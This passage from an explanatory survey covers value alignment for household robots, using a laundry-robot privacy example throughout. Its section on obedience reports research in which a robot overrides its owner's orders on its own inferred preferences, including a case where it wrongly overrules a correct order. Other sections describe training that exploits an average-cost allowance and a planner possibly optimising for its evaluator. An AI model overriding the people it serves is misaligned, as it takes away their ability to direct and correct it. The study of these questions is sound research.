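The constitution helped a lot at either step, while a filter without rules did not help. Ahn and colleagues report the best results with the constitution at both steps. The unsafe prompt followed by the constitutional filter produced a slightly higher percentage of acceptable tasks, but that percentage is based on only 15 tasks, and the filter had rejected most of the others. With the constitution at both steps, 25 of the 30 tasks that passed the filter were acceptable, so about one in six tasks given to the robot would still have been unsuitable.

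Ordinary scenes were easier for the filter, which caught 17 of the 31 unacceptable tasks among the 259 proposed. It also discarded 28 acceptable tasks, a mistake the researchers considered better than letting bad tasks through. The other 14 bad tasks all went to human operators, who refused them. Ahn and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot guarantee that a model will follow its instructions, so the system needs some human supervision. They also gave the robots conventional safety controls that do not depend on a language model.

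The rules also depend on the VLM's description of the scene. If the description leaves out a person in bed and lists only a bed, a lamp and a heap of bedding, even a well-written rule about people will not be applied. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this bottleneck between seeing and reasoning.

Researchers later generated constitutions instead of writing each rule by hand, and tested robots' judgement with the ASIMOV benchmark (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). But better wording may not be enough. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) found that VLMs told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their default preferences chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average.

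### Limits on cost during training

A constitution guides the model that proposes tasks but doesn't change the low-level policy. To change how the robot moves, developers can build the value into training. Rewarding success alone is not enough, because a robot can complete its task while behaving unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for this gap between success and safety in VLAs.

The simplest remedy is a penalty. In a larger flat than before, the bedroom route takes 60 seconds and the detour takes 90. Going through the bedroom counts as 1 unit of privacy loss, and the detour counts as 0.1, perhaps because the robot passes the open bedroom door. The designer sets a penalty in seconds for each unit of privacy loss, and the robot takes the route with the lowest total of travel time and penalty.

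| Price of one unit of privacy cost | Bedroom total | Detour total | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 | 90 | Bedroom |
| 20 seconds | 80 | 92 | Bedroom |
| 33.3 seconds | 93.3 | 93.3 | Tie |
| 40 seconds | 100 | 94 | Detour |

The routes tie when 60 + λ = 90 + 0.1λ, where λ is the privacy penalty in seconds, which gives λ = 33.3. Any higher penalty makes the detour preferable. But few people could say how many seconds privacy is worth, and the right penalty also depends on the building. If somebody leaves a ladder in the hall and the detour takes 200 seconds, a penalty of 40 sends the robot back through the bedroom, and keeping it out would require a penalty of about 156.

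Constrained reinforcement learning spares the designer from choosing a price. Reinforcement learning is the reward-based kind of training, in which a policy improves by trial and error. In the constrained version, the designer sets a limit on each cost:

maximise R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i

Here R(π) is the average reward that policy π earns, Cᵢ(π) is its average cost of type i, and dᵢ is the limit. A common way to solve the problem is to give each cost a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, which acts as an adjustable price. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

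R(π) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

and raises a multiplier whenever its cost is over the limit and lowers it whenever the cost is under. If a ladder blocks the hall, the price climbs until the average cost is back within the limit.

SafeVLA, a method from 2025, applies constrained learning to vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes it as maximising the return from the task while keeping each safety cost under its own budget. Researchers test it in Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated indoor tasks in which a mobile robot must find, pick up or fetch objects. SafeVLA's costs concern physical safety, so extending it to privacy would require defining a privacy cost and a way to measure it in the simulator.

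A low safety cost doesn't show that a robot did its task, since a robot that stays still can also have a low cost. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) tested ways of choosing among the actions that SafeVLA models propose, with 160 to 200 episodes per method on each task. It reports cost together with task completion and episode length, because cost can also be low when an episode ends before the robot reaches the goal.

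*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that training with multipliers often leaves some violations in place or makes the robot overly cautious. ShieldVLA instead trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. Training rewards progress on the task while the robot can stay safe, and rewards moving back toward safety when it nears the edge of the safe region. Its developers report safety costs 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher, but these figures need an independent check.

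A robot that learns by trial and error also has to do unsafe things to learn that they are unsafe. *SafeDojo* (2026) lists unsafe exploration and the large number of trials they need among the weaknesses of constrained methods that learn without a model of the world. It trains the policy with a network that predicts future video from the robot's actions, so the robot makes some of its mistakes in predicted video.

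### What an average permits

Suppose the designer of the laundry robot limits the average privacy cost to 0.2. The robot may still walk in on the sleeper on up to one trip in nine, even though each of those trips costs 1. Trips that avoid the bedroom cost 0.1, so if the robot uses the bedroom on a share p of its trips, its average cost is p + 0.1(1 − p). This stays within 0.2 as long as p is no more than 1/9.

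Training will tend to use up this allowance, because the bedroom route is faster. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and, after each round of training, changes by ten times the average cost minus the limit. For simplicity, suppose also that the robot fully adapts to the new multiplier each time. For five rounds it goes through the bedroom and exceeds the limit by 0.8, so the multiplier rises by 8 seconds per round until it reaches 40. The robot then switches to the detour. Its cost is now 0.1 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 1 second per round until it reaches 33, just below the value at which the two routes tie, and the robot goes back through the bedroom. That round raises the multiplier to 41, and the robot takes the detour for eight rounds before using the bedroom again. This nine-round cycle then repeats.

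If the robot always took the detour, its average trip would take 90 seconds. With the permitted mixture, the average is 86.7 seconds. The robot disturbs someone on every ninth trip to save an average of 3.3 seconds per trip, which is acceptable under the terms of its training.

A limit on the average permits this because trips under the limit offset trips over it. Each detour is 0.1 under the limit, so eight detours offset one intrusion that is 0.8 over. But the eight quiet trips don't compensate the sleeper for the intrusion.

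The problem is worse when the bedroom is often empty. Suppose that walking through an empty bedroom counts as zero and that somebody is asleep there on one trip in five. The robot can then take the bedroom route every time, disturb the sleeper whenever there is one, and still average exactly 0.2. If the average covers several people, a family that is rarely in bed when the robot delivers laundry could use very little of the allowance, leaving the robot free to use nearly all of it disturbing a guest who works nights.

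Tightening the limit helps only until it reaches 0.1, where the robot must always take the detour. Any higher limit allows some intrusions, and no policy can meet a lower one, because even the detour counts as 0.1. The designer can also set separate limits for occupied rooms or for each person. This removes some of the worst cases but still allows fewer intrusions on one night to offset more on another.

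A hard rule would apply the limit to every trip. With a ceiling of 0.2 per trip, the robot could never go through the bedroom while someone sleeps there, however many detours it had taken before. This is closer to how rights are supposed to work, and Gabriel thought reward-based training would handle rights badly. Engineers usually train on averages anyway because they can estimate an average from a batch of simulated runs, but they can't use those runs to prove that a neural network will never break a rule.

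*VLSA* (2025) makes a similar criticism of SafeVLA. It argues that reinforcement learning alone usually treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour in use still depends on a probabilistic model's output. It proposes a layer that enforces explicit physical constraints while the robot runs, without retraining the model.

Hard rules have drawbacks too. If the ladder blocks the hall completely, the robot has to leave the laundry on the landing. If the robot hears someone fall in the bedroom, a strict privacy rule keeps it outside, so the designer has to write an exception for emergencies and define what counts as one. A hard rule still seems right for a serious intrusion, such as filming someone undressing, because no amount of time saved could justify it. For small nuisances, such as wheel noise in the hall, an average is probably good enough.

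### A separate module for values

Duties, rules and limits mostly restrain a robot that already has a task. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent that decides what to do when nobody has given it an instruction. Their system, ValuePlanner, puts a values module above the planner.

The module works from a list of seven values and a set of weights that describes a character, such as an achiever or a hedonist. At each step t, an action may raise or lower each value, and the total for a run is

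ΔV = Σₜ (w₁ × gain in value 1 + … + w₇ × gain in value 7)

A language model proposes a sequence of goals that should make this total large, and a second prompt has a model criticise the sequence and ask for improvements, over four rounds. A classical planning program then searches for actions that achieve each goal, using an explicit description of the objects in the home and what each action does. If it finds no plan, the goal is impossible according to that description, so this step filters out goals that the language model has made up. After each goal, the language model reviews the remaining ones and can merge or reorder them.

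Zhang and colleagues tested ValuePlanner in a simulated home with five characters and two starting conditions, rested or exhausted. It scored 17.1 on total value gained, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other agents that run on language models. It also used about 16 types of action, while the others used 7 to 11. A language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed well with the judgements of 13 people who were asked which of two runs served the values better.

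The result is weaker evidence that the agent follows its assigned values. To measure this, the evaluator inferred the agent's ranking of the seven values from a run and compared it with the true ranking. ValuePlanner scored 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match, and the other agents scored between 0.75 and 0.81. So it gained more value overall, but its behaviour did not reflect its particular weights any better than theirs did. Without the critic, its total fell to 12.4, close to the best rival's. The critic is instructed to increase the same total that the evaluator measures, so some of the gain may come from optimising for the test. The step that revises the remaining goals did not raise the total. The version without it scored 18.3, although it failed to carry out its plans slightly more often.

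For a household robot, the larger difficulty is that these values are the agent's own. The simulated home has no other people in it, so the hedonist's leisure and the steward's cleaning disturb no one. To meet the working definition of value-following, the weights would have to represent the values of the people the robot affects, and the list of values would have to include privacy.

Adding it would bring back the problem of deciding how much time a unit of privacy is worth. ValuePlanner adds up weighted gains, so with weights of 1 per second saved and 33.3 per unit of privacy, the two routes through the flat tie as before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to putting every value on one scale applies too.

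The goals in this design also leave out the route the robot takes. Zhang and colleagues instruct the language model to specify only the desired final state, and they forbid goals about where the agent is at a given moment, because such goals led to pointless plans. "Basket in the kitchen" is true after either route, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan would choose the shorter route through the bedroom. A designer who foresaw this problem could add a fact such as "the sleeper has not been disturbed", which becomes permanently false once the robot enters the bedroom, and make it part of the goal.

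### Who writes the list

Zhang and colleagues started from Schwartz's ten basic values and adapted them using their own judgment. They dropped power, tradition and universalism as irrelevant to a single agent at home. They split security in two and merged benevolence with conformity, because the agent had nobody else to be kind to or obey. They also replaced self-direction with a new value, the satisfaction of doing everyday things properly. Each step is reasonable for an agent living alone, but leaving out tradition would be a serious mistake in a home with a grandmother who keeps the Sabbath.

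Value-sensitive design is a more systematic way to draw up the list. Batya Friedman, an information scientist, and her colleagues began developing it in the 1990s for computer systems in general. Designers identify who will use a system, who else it will affect, and which values are at stake for each group. They interview and observe those people to learn what the values mean to them in practice. Then they examine how technical features would support or damage the values, and repeat the process as the design changes.

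The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted the method to care robots. She starts from what makes care good, including attentiveness to the patient, competence and the patient's response to the care, and asks how a robot would change these in a specific practice, such as lifting someone out of bed. A robot that lifts patients by itself spares the nurse's back but takes the nurse away from the patient. An exoskeleton that the nurse wears gives the same strength and keeps the two in contact. Designers can therefore take the value of contact into account when they choose which machine to build, before anyone writes a reward function.

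Designers who applied the method to the laundry robot would count the guest as an affected person from the start. They might also learn that people mind the robot's camera far more than they mind it driving through the room. In that case, a cover that slides over the lens at the bedroom door would protect privacy better than a more accurate weight for the detour in the robot's objective.

The method is slow, and the quality of its list depends on who is consulted. For their test scenarios, Han and colleagues simulated people instead. They had language models write the reactions of each person in the household, then extracted the values from those reactions. This is a practical way to produce thousands of examples, but it involved no actual residents. Consulting real residents may also help less than hoped, since people in the focus groups had hardly considered that a robot might clash with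 their values. Even a good list does not specify the weights, thresholds and limits.

### Situations that nobody listed

The most common objection to writing values into a robot's rules is that nobody can foresee every situation. Anderson and Anderson agree that it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to program the right response to every decision a robot might face, so they prefer general principles to a catalogue of cases. Suppose a guest falls asleep on a sofa in the hall. A robot with the rule "keep out of occupied bedrooms" would roll right past him, because the hall is not a bedroom. A principle about people's privacy would at least give the robot a reason to hesitate.

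Principles only partly solve the problem. The medication principle can handle new combinations of harm, benefit and autonomy, but no other consideration affects the result. Cost limits have the same gap, since training can only limit costs that someone has defined. ValuePlanner cannot update its description of the world, so it could not discover, for example, that a bowl also works as a lid.

Rules in plain language cover the widest range of situations, because a language model can apply "respect people's privacy" to things no rule mentions, such as a sofa. ShieldVLA gets some of this flexibility in training by using a vision-language model to score scenes against a written rubric, so people don't have to label every unsafe moment. But plain-language rules are less reliable, because broader wording leaves more to the model's interpretation. Even with fairly concrete rules, AutoRT's filter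 missed 14 of 31 unsuitable tasks.

A list of rules can still be useful if the designer decides what the robot should do when no rule applies. AutoRT's filter could reject a task, and a home robot could stop or ask someone. But stopping is a poor default when somebody has fallen, and people will soon switch off a robot that asks about every sofa. It therefore makes sense to write rules by hand for the few very important things that designers know in advance, such as not filming people in bed. A household's ordinary preferences are too numerous and specific to write down this way, so many researchers try to infer the reward from what people do.

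## Learning values from people's choices and corrections

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of someone's behaviour to infer the reward function that person is maximising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem this way in 2000. If a resident always carries her own laundry through the hall, although the bedroom route is half a minute faster, a robot could infer that avoiding something about the bedroom route matters more to her than saving the time.

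Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation such as travel time or distance from a person:

r = θ₁ × feature 1 + … + θₙ × feature n

The designer picks the features, and the robot has to learn their weights θ. People can provide evidence about the weights by doing the task themselves, choosing between two of the robot's attempts, or pushing the robot off its course.

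### From a choice to a belief

People don't always choose the option they value most, so the robot needs a model of how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal rewards, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It approaches 100% as A's advantage grows but never reaches it, so the model always allows for a mistaken choice.

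In the larger flat, the detour takes 30 seconds longer than the bedroom route but loses 0.9 fewer units of privacy. Suppose a resident's reward falls by 1 for every 30 seconds and by p for every unit of privacy lost. The detour's reward is then higher than the bedroom route's by 0.9p − 1. This difference is −1 for a hurried resident with p = 0 and about 2 for a privacy-minded resident with p = 3.33.

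According to the model, the privacy-minded resident chooses the detour 88% of the time and the hurried one 27% of the time. If the robot starts by assigning each hypothesis a probability of 50% and then sees the resident choose the detour once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the resident is privacy-minded to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%.

| Choices seen so far | Privacy-minded | Hurried |
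|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Detour | 77% | 23% |
| Detour, detour | 91% | 9% |
| Detour, detour, bedroom | 64% | 36% |

The trip through the bedroom is stronger evidence that the resident is not privacy-minded than one detour is that they are, because a privacy-minded resident would choose the bedroom route only 12% of the time.

### Comparing attempts

Robots that learn from camera images usually replace the two hypotheses with a neural network that scores recordings. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make people's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

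People giving feedback typically have to say which of two recordings is better overall. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out that this can be hard. For example, when putting toast on a plate, the robot may use its gripper fingers in one recording, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in the other. Their method lets people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better recording on each. A single reward model scores recordings on whichever criterion it receives as text. The policy is trained to follow target scores for a fixed set of criteria, so users can change the targets without retraining it.

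The researchers tested the new method on four tasks with a real robot arm, including folding shorts and laying a table, with 20 attempts per method. It beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points. Policies trained only on success or failure put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. But in one simulated task, the new method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for learning from overall preferences with a matched number of comparisons, and that difference is within the margins of error.

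People used 41 labels on the toast task, across 1,477 judgements of 295 pairs. Some of their criteria, such as hygiene, are closer to values than an overall verdict is. The method resembles the first stage of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of decisions, in which a person evaluates the options under each value separately. A household could add privacy as a criterion, provided the recordings show who was in the room.

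### Pushing the robot

A person can also correct a robot by hand. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong weights. If an arm carries a coffee mug too high above the table and someone presses it down, the robot revises its weights and replans the rest of its path.

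Because the robot learns a reward and not just a new path, the correction carries over to other situations. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table. The reward includes a penalty for human effort, so the robot does best when nobody has to push it.

Pushes are imprecise, though. A resident who shoves the laundry robot away from the bedroom door may also slow it down and move it towards the opposite wall. If the robot treated every change as intentional, it would wrongly learn that she wants it to move slowly and stay close to walls. Losey and colleagues reduce this unintended learning by updating only the feature most closely correlated with the correction, but a person who wants to change two things may then have to push twice. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses a related problem by interpreting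 several pushes together.

Losey and colleagues ran two user studies with a seven-joint robot arm that started each task with the wrong objective. In the first study, participants taught the arm the correct objective partway through the task, and they preferred robots that learned from their pushes.

### Teaching as a cooperative game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot watch people and copy their reward function. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot whose owner wants coffee in the morning would end up wanting coffee for itself. The second is that an efficient demonstration often teaches poorly. For example, someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

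They therefore describe teaching as a two-player game. The person knows the weights θ, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. Both players receive the person's reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either as a separate goal.

In their example of a small factory, the person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 of either item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, and at the start the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

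For a person with θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so an expert acting alone would make two staples. A robot that assumes she acts like this expert can infer only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 during the lesson and gains 4.1 afterwards.

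Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions per condition. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. Demonstrations chosen to be instructive visited several good areas, and the robot performed better afterwards. A resident teaching the laundry robot might likewise take the hall while someone is asleep and the bedroom route once that person has left, even if she isn't in a hurry.

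The best results require the person to teach well and the robot to interpret her actions as teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both players to follow such a plan. Calculating the plan also takes a lot of computation, although *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces it by an exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. McKinlay and colleagues think the game is the likely origin of the view that value alignment means coordinating objective functions.

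### When a robot should disobey

A robot may receive an order that conflicts with its estimate of what its owner wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence about θ and then takes the action that is best according to its estimate. They assume that the owner is "noisily rational", meaning that she can give any order but is more likely to give a better one.

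If the owner always gives the best order, the robot should always obey. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of her is correct, a robot that infers her preferences does better on average than one that always obeys. It must sometimes disobey to do better, since an obedient robot carries out all her mistaken orders. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by inferring her preferences, but the longer it takes to learn them.

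If the two detours in the laundry example were orders, and the resident then ordered the robot to go through the bedroom, the robot would assign a 64% probability to her being privacy-minded. The detour would be better on average by 0.64 × 2 − 0.36 × 1, or about 0.9, so the robot would treat the latest order as a mistake and go by the hall. If the resident is privacy-minded and someone is asleep in the bedroom, she gains 2 from this. The robot could also ask her, but the model doesn't include that option.

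Now suppose the guest left that morning, and the robot's model has no feature for whether a room is occupied. The detour protects no one and is worse by 1 than the bedroom route for either type of resident, so the order to take the bedroom route was correct. The robot overruled it because it treated the bedroom as if the guest were still asleep there. If its model had included occupancy, the robot would have obeyed.

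Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient one. A designer who is unsure should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

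A robot can also check for missing features. In one version, it obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, infers weights from that order alone and tests whether they would lead it to the action ordered. If they often don't, its features probably leave out something the owner cares about, so it continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

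### Tuning VLAs on preferences

*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) describes two methods that developers of vision-language-action models have borrowed from language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model on people's comparisons, then tunes the policy to maximise the reward that model predicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy without a reward model, by contrasting preferred and rejected behaviour.

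DPO needs a good and a bad action from the same situation, which is hard to get from a robot because some actions, such as dropping a cup, can't be undone. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for such pairs by having a person watch the VLA and take over when it gets into difficulty. Their method labels the ten steps before a takeover as undesirable and the person's corrections as desirable. Training then makes the desirable actions more likely and the undesirable ones less likely, while keeping the model close to its earlier version.

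They collected 50 such recordings for each of four simulated tasks, and the average success rate rose from 40.5% to 48%. DPO with artificial bad actions lowered it to 37%. On a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a peg, 20 recordings raised success from 65% to 85%, or four more successes in 20 trials. These preferences concern only task success, because people took over when the robot was about to fail. If a resident took over because the robot was filming a guest, training would make the robot's last ten actions less likely without recording her reason. *STARE-VLA* (2025) defines preference even more narrowly, with a success as the "chosen" recording and a failure as the "rejected" one.

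*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a robot satisfies a person's preference separately from whether it completes the task. Many of the benchmark's 312 simulated tasks come with a written preference, such as keeping the arm away from the stove or picking up a mug by its handle. Without special training, the VLA π0.5 completed 97.5% of attempts with a preference about movement but scored 24% on satisfying the preference. With preferences about technique, it completed every attempt and scored 25%. A successful attempt can earn 25%, 75% or 100% of the satisfaction score, so a model that completed every attempt but always earned the lowest credit would also score 25%.

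After fine-tuning on demonstrations that followed the preferences, satisfaction rose to 82%, but it fell to 28% when the researchers changed the scene's layout. When a preference conflicted with the task, the model completed the task in 33% of trials, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in the rest. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports better results on a real robot, where its method raised preference following from 52.5% to 92.5% with similar task success.

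Both studies are about how a robot performs a task, which is closer to values than whether it succeeds alone. Keeping an arm away from a stove resembles keeping a robot out of a bedroom. But the benchmark's designers came up with the preferences themselves and asked 15 people how plausible they were, and a program generated the demonstrations. The models learned to follow stated preferences, but nobody tested whether they could infer the values behind them.

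### Do choices reveal values?

Several reward functions can fit the same choices. An owner who takes the detour, for example, may be protecting either a sleeper or a new carpet. A trip while the bedroom is empty would help distinguish the two, because the model predicts that the privacy-minded resident then takes the detour 27% of the time, while a carpet owner whose reward difference stays at 2 takes it 88% of the time. Instructive teaching therefore resolves much of this ambiguity, as long as someone has thought of both explanations.

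Some ambiguity remains even with well-chosen trips. Under the noisily rational model, a person with strong preferences who chooses erratically behaves just like a person with mild preferences who chooses consistently. Milli and colleagues show that a robot using the best-fitting weights takes the same actions either way, so the ambiguity does little harm when the robot serves one person. But if the robot has to weigh one resident's privacy against another's time, it needs to know how strongly each feels, and it can't learn that from their choices alone.

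People's mistakes are a problem mainly when they are systematic, because random slips average out over many choices. A resident may cut through the bedroom out of habit and regret it when she remembers the guest. After three such trips, a robot that started at 50% would be more than 99% sure that she is hurried. Milli and colleagues concede that people are not noisily rational, and point to work by Owain Evans and colleagues that models people as inconsistent over time and sometimes misinformed. These models are more realistic, but the robot then has to work out both what someone values and how she goes wrong from the same few choices.

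Even a perfect model of the teacher may not protect the other people in the home. If the owner doesn't care whether the robot wakes the lodger, the robot will go through his room. The obedience result doesn't help, because it measures only the value to the owner. Owners are often considerate, so their choices reflect some of the lodger's interests, but the robot still gives the lodger only as much weight as the owner does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their game to several people with competing objectives, but leave this to future work.

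Physical corrections might help here, because anyone within reach can push a robot, including a guest who has no account with the manufacturer. They would still leave out people who can't push it, such as someone who is asleep. Losey and colleagues also model one person with one set of weights, so a robot built this way would treat the guest's push as evidence about the owner. To avoid this, it would need a separate estimate for each person and a rule for combining the estimates.

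The hardest problem is that the robot may lack the feature that matters. A robot with no feature for sleeping people will attribute the resident's detours to something it does measure, such as the width of the hall. Adding many features, as Milli and colleagues recommend, works only if the right one is among them. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) proposes that robots learn from people which aspects of a task matter before they learn the task. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should make this an explicit goal, because people ultimately judge how well a robot performs.

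The results of Li and colleagues support this approach. Preference satisfaction fell sharply in new layouts, which suggests that the model had partly learned the scene instead of the preference. Training worked better when it included demonstrations in the same scenes without any preference, probably because they helped the model distinguish the preference from the scene. Similarly, the laundry robot could see occupied and empty bedrooms before inferring how much the difference matters to the resident. It would then have the right concept, but it could still fail to detect the sleeper.

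## Robust perception and robust learned behaviour

A robot may learn to keep out of occupied bedrooms in one brightly lit flat where people are easy to see, and then work in a dim home where people are hard to see. Engineers call this difference between the conditions of training and use a distribution shift. A robust robot keeps the required behaviour despite the shift.

Whether a robot counts as robust depends on which behaviour is required of it. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) treats a VLA as robust if the robot still completes its task from start to finish. Value-following needs a stricter test. If the hall light fails and the laundry robot reaches the kitchen through a room where someone is asleep, it completes its task but no longer protects the sleeper's privacy. If it instead gives up and leaves the basket on the landing, it still respects that value, even though it fails the task.

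*具身智能安全* (陆, 黄 and colleagues, 2025), a report on a Chinese workshop on embodied AI safety, summarises a talk by Yang Yaodong of Peking University. Yang distinguishes a model's ability to follow human values of its own accord from its ability to withstand interference and unfamiliar scenes. The distinction helps to divide up the research, but a sleeper needs the model to have both abilities at once, and Yang also calls for methods that secure them together.

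### Missing the person in the room

A robot can respect someone's privacy only if it detects the person, or at least a sign such as a closed door. Suppose the bedroom is occupied on 40% of the laundry robot's trips, and the robot goes in whenever it sees nobody. In good light it misses 5% of occupants, so it intrudes on 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% of trips. In dim light it misses 30% of them and intrudes on 12% of trips.

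| Light | Occupants missed | Trips with an intrusion | Chance that a room that looks empty is occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Dim | 30% | 12% | 16.7% |

The last column is the number of trips with an intrusion divided by the number of trips on which the robot sees nobody, assuming that it never sees a person who isn't there. With one trip a day, the robot would intrude about 7 times a year in good light and about 44 times in dim light, even though its values are the same in both. Doubling the weight its designers give to privacy would not prevent any of these intrusions, because the robot assumes a room is empty when it sees nobody there.

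Other perception errors keep a robot away when it is needed. A robot that fails to recognise a cry for help will stay outside the bedroom to protect privacy while the person inside needs someone to come in. Making the robot more reluctant to enter would reduce intrusions but make this mistake worse, whereas better perception would help with both.

Perception errors also spread to later stages. TranSpread's press release *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026), about a survey of robots that run on vision-language models, explains that biased training data or weak vision can lead a model to describe objects that are not there, and the robot may then plan as if they were. People can also cause such failures deliberately. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns that a single failure can cascade through a long sequence of actions.

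### Tests with altered scenes

Researchers have measured how well VLAs perform when conditions change, mostly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one thing at a time: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. Later papers tested newer models under the same changes, including w²VLA in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026). The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

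| Model | No change | Camera | Lighting | Layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | 87.0 | 67.3 | 88.6 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 | 91.2 |

Of the four changes in the table, moving the camera reduced performance the most for three of the four models, although an unusual starting pose for the arm affected π0 and OpenVLA-OFT even more. Fei and colleagues describe the camera changes as modest, which is true of turning the camera by a few degrees but hardly of doubling its distance from the scene. Newer designs handle particular changes better. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which expresses movements relative to what the robot currently sees instead of in fixed coordinates, succeeded in 69.7% of attempts with a changed camera and 98.3% with changed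 lighting. ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2% of attempts when the arm started in an unusual pose, compared with 6.6% for π0. But ΔWAM did worse than either older model in the table when the layout changed, so doing well under one kind of change is poor evidence that a model will cope with another.

Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera completely and left the camera on the robot arm's wrist working. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts, because the wrist camera shows the gripper and the object from close up, where a change of lighting matters less. The success rates of three models without a wrist camera fell by 50 to 72 percentage points when the lighting changed. These results are only partly reassuring for a robot that works at night, because a close-up of the laundry basket won't help it notice someone asleep on the far side of a dark room.

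*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added faults that occur inside the robot, such as delayed commands and wrong readings of the arm's position. It tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, with 93,800 attempts in total. The models completed 79% to 97% of undisturbed attempts and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting the models' success to a third of its usual rate on average. Some models got steadily worse as the disturbance grew. Under motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its usual success rate at the mildest strength, 36% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest.

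Disturbances in a home also tend to occur together. A camera needs longer exposures in the dark, so a robot turning through an unlit doorway gets images that are both dim and blurred. When Fei and colleagues applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT, the pairs reduced performance more than expected from their separate effects.

Changes of wording gave the strangest results. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only slightly when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, and on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When they changed the target in the instruction from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, models' success fell almost to zero, and they often still went for the soup. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models ignore language, but this seems too strong, because Chen and colleagues found that even a mild distracting instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success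 to almost nothing. Its use of language probably varies with the task and the type of wording. The *Colosseum V2* benchmark (Morgan et al., 2026) can test this by swapping the instruction for one from another task, replacing it with random words or removing it. This matters for human values because a robot might repeat the route it knows even after a resident says "not through the bedroom".

All these figures measure task success. Chen and colleagues, for instance, keep LIBERO's original success check for every disturbed attempt, and that check covers only the task. The results show that behaviour learned from demonstrations can be fragile, so there is reason to expect the same of considerate behaviour learned in the same way. They don't show how fragile it would be, because a robot can fail its task without disturbing anyone, for example by hitting a wall in the dark, and can complete its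 task even if it disturbs someone sleeping nearby.

### Learning the wrong cue

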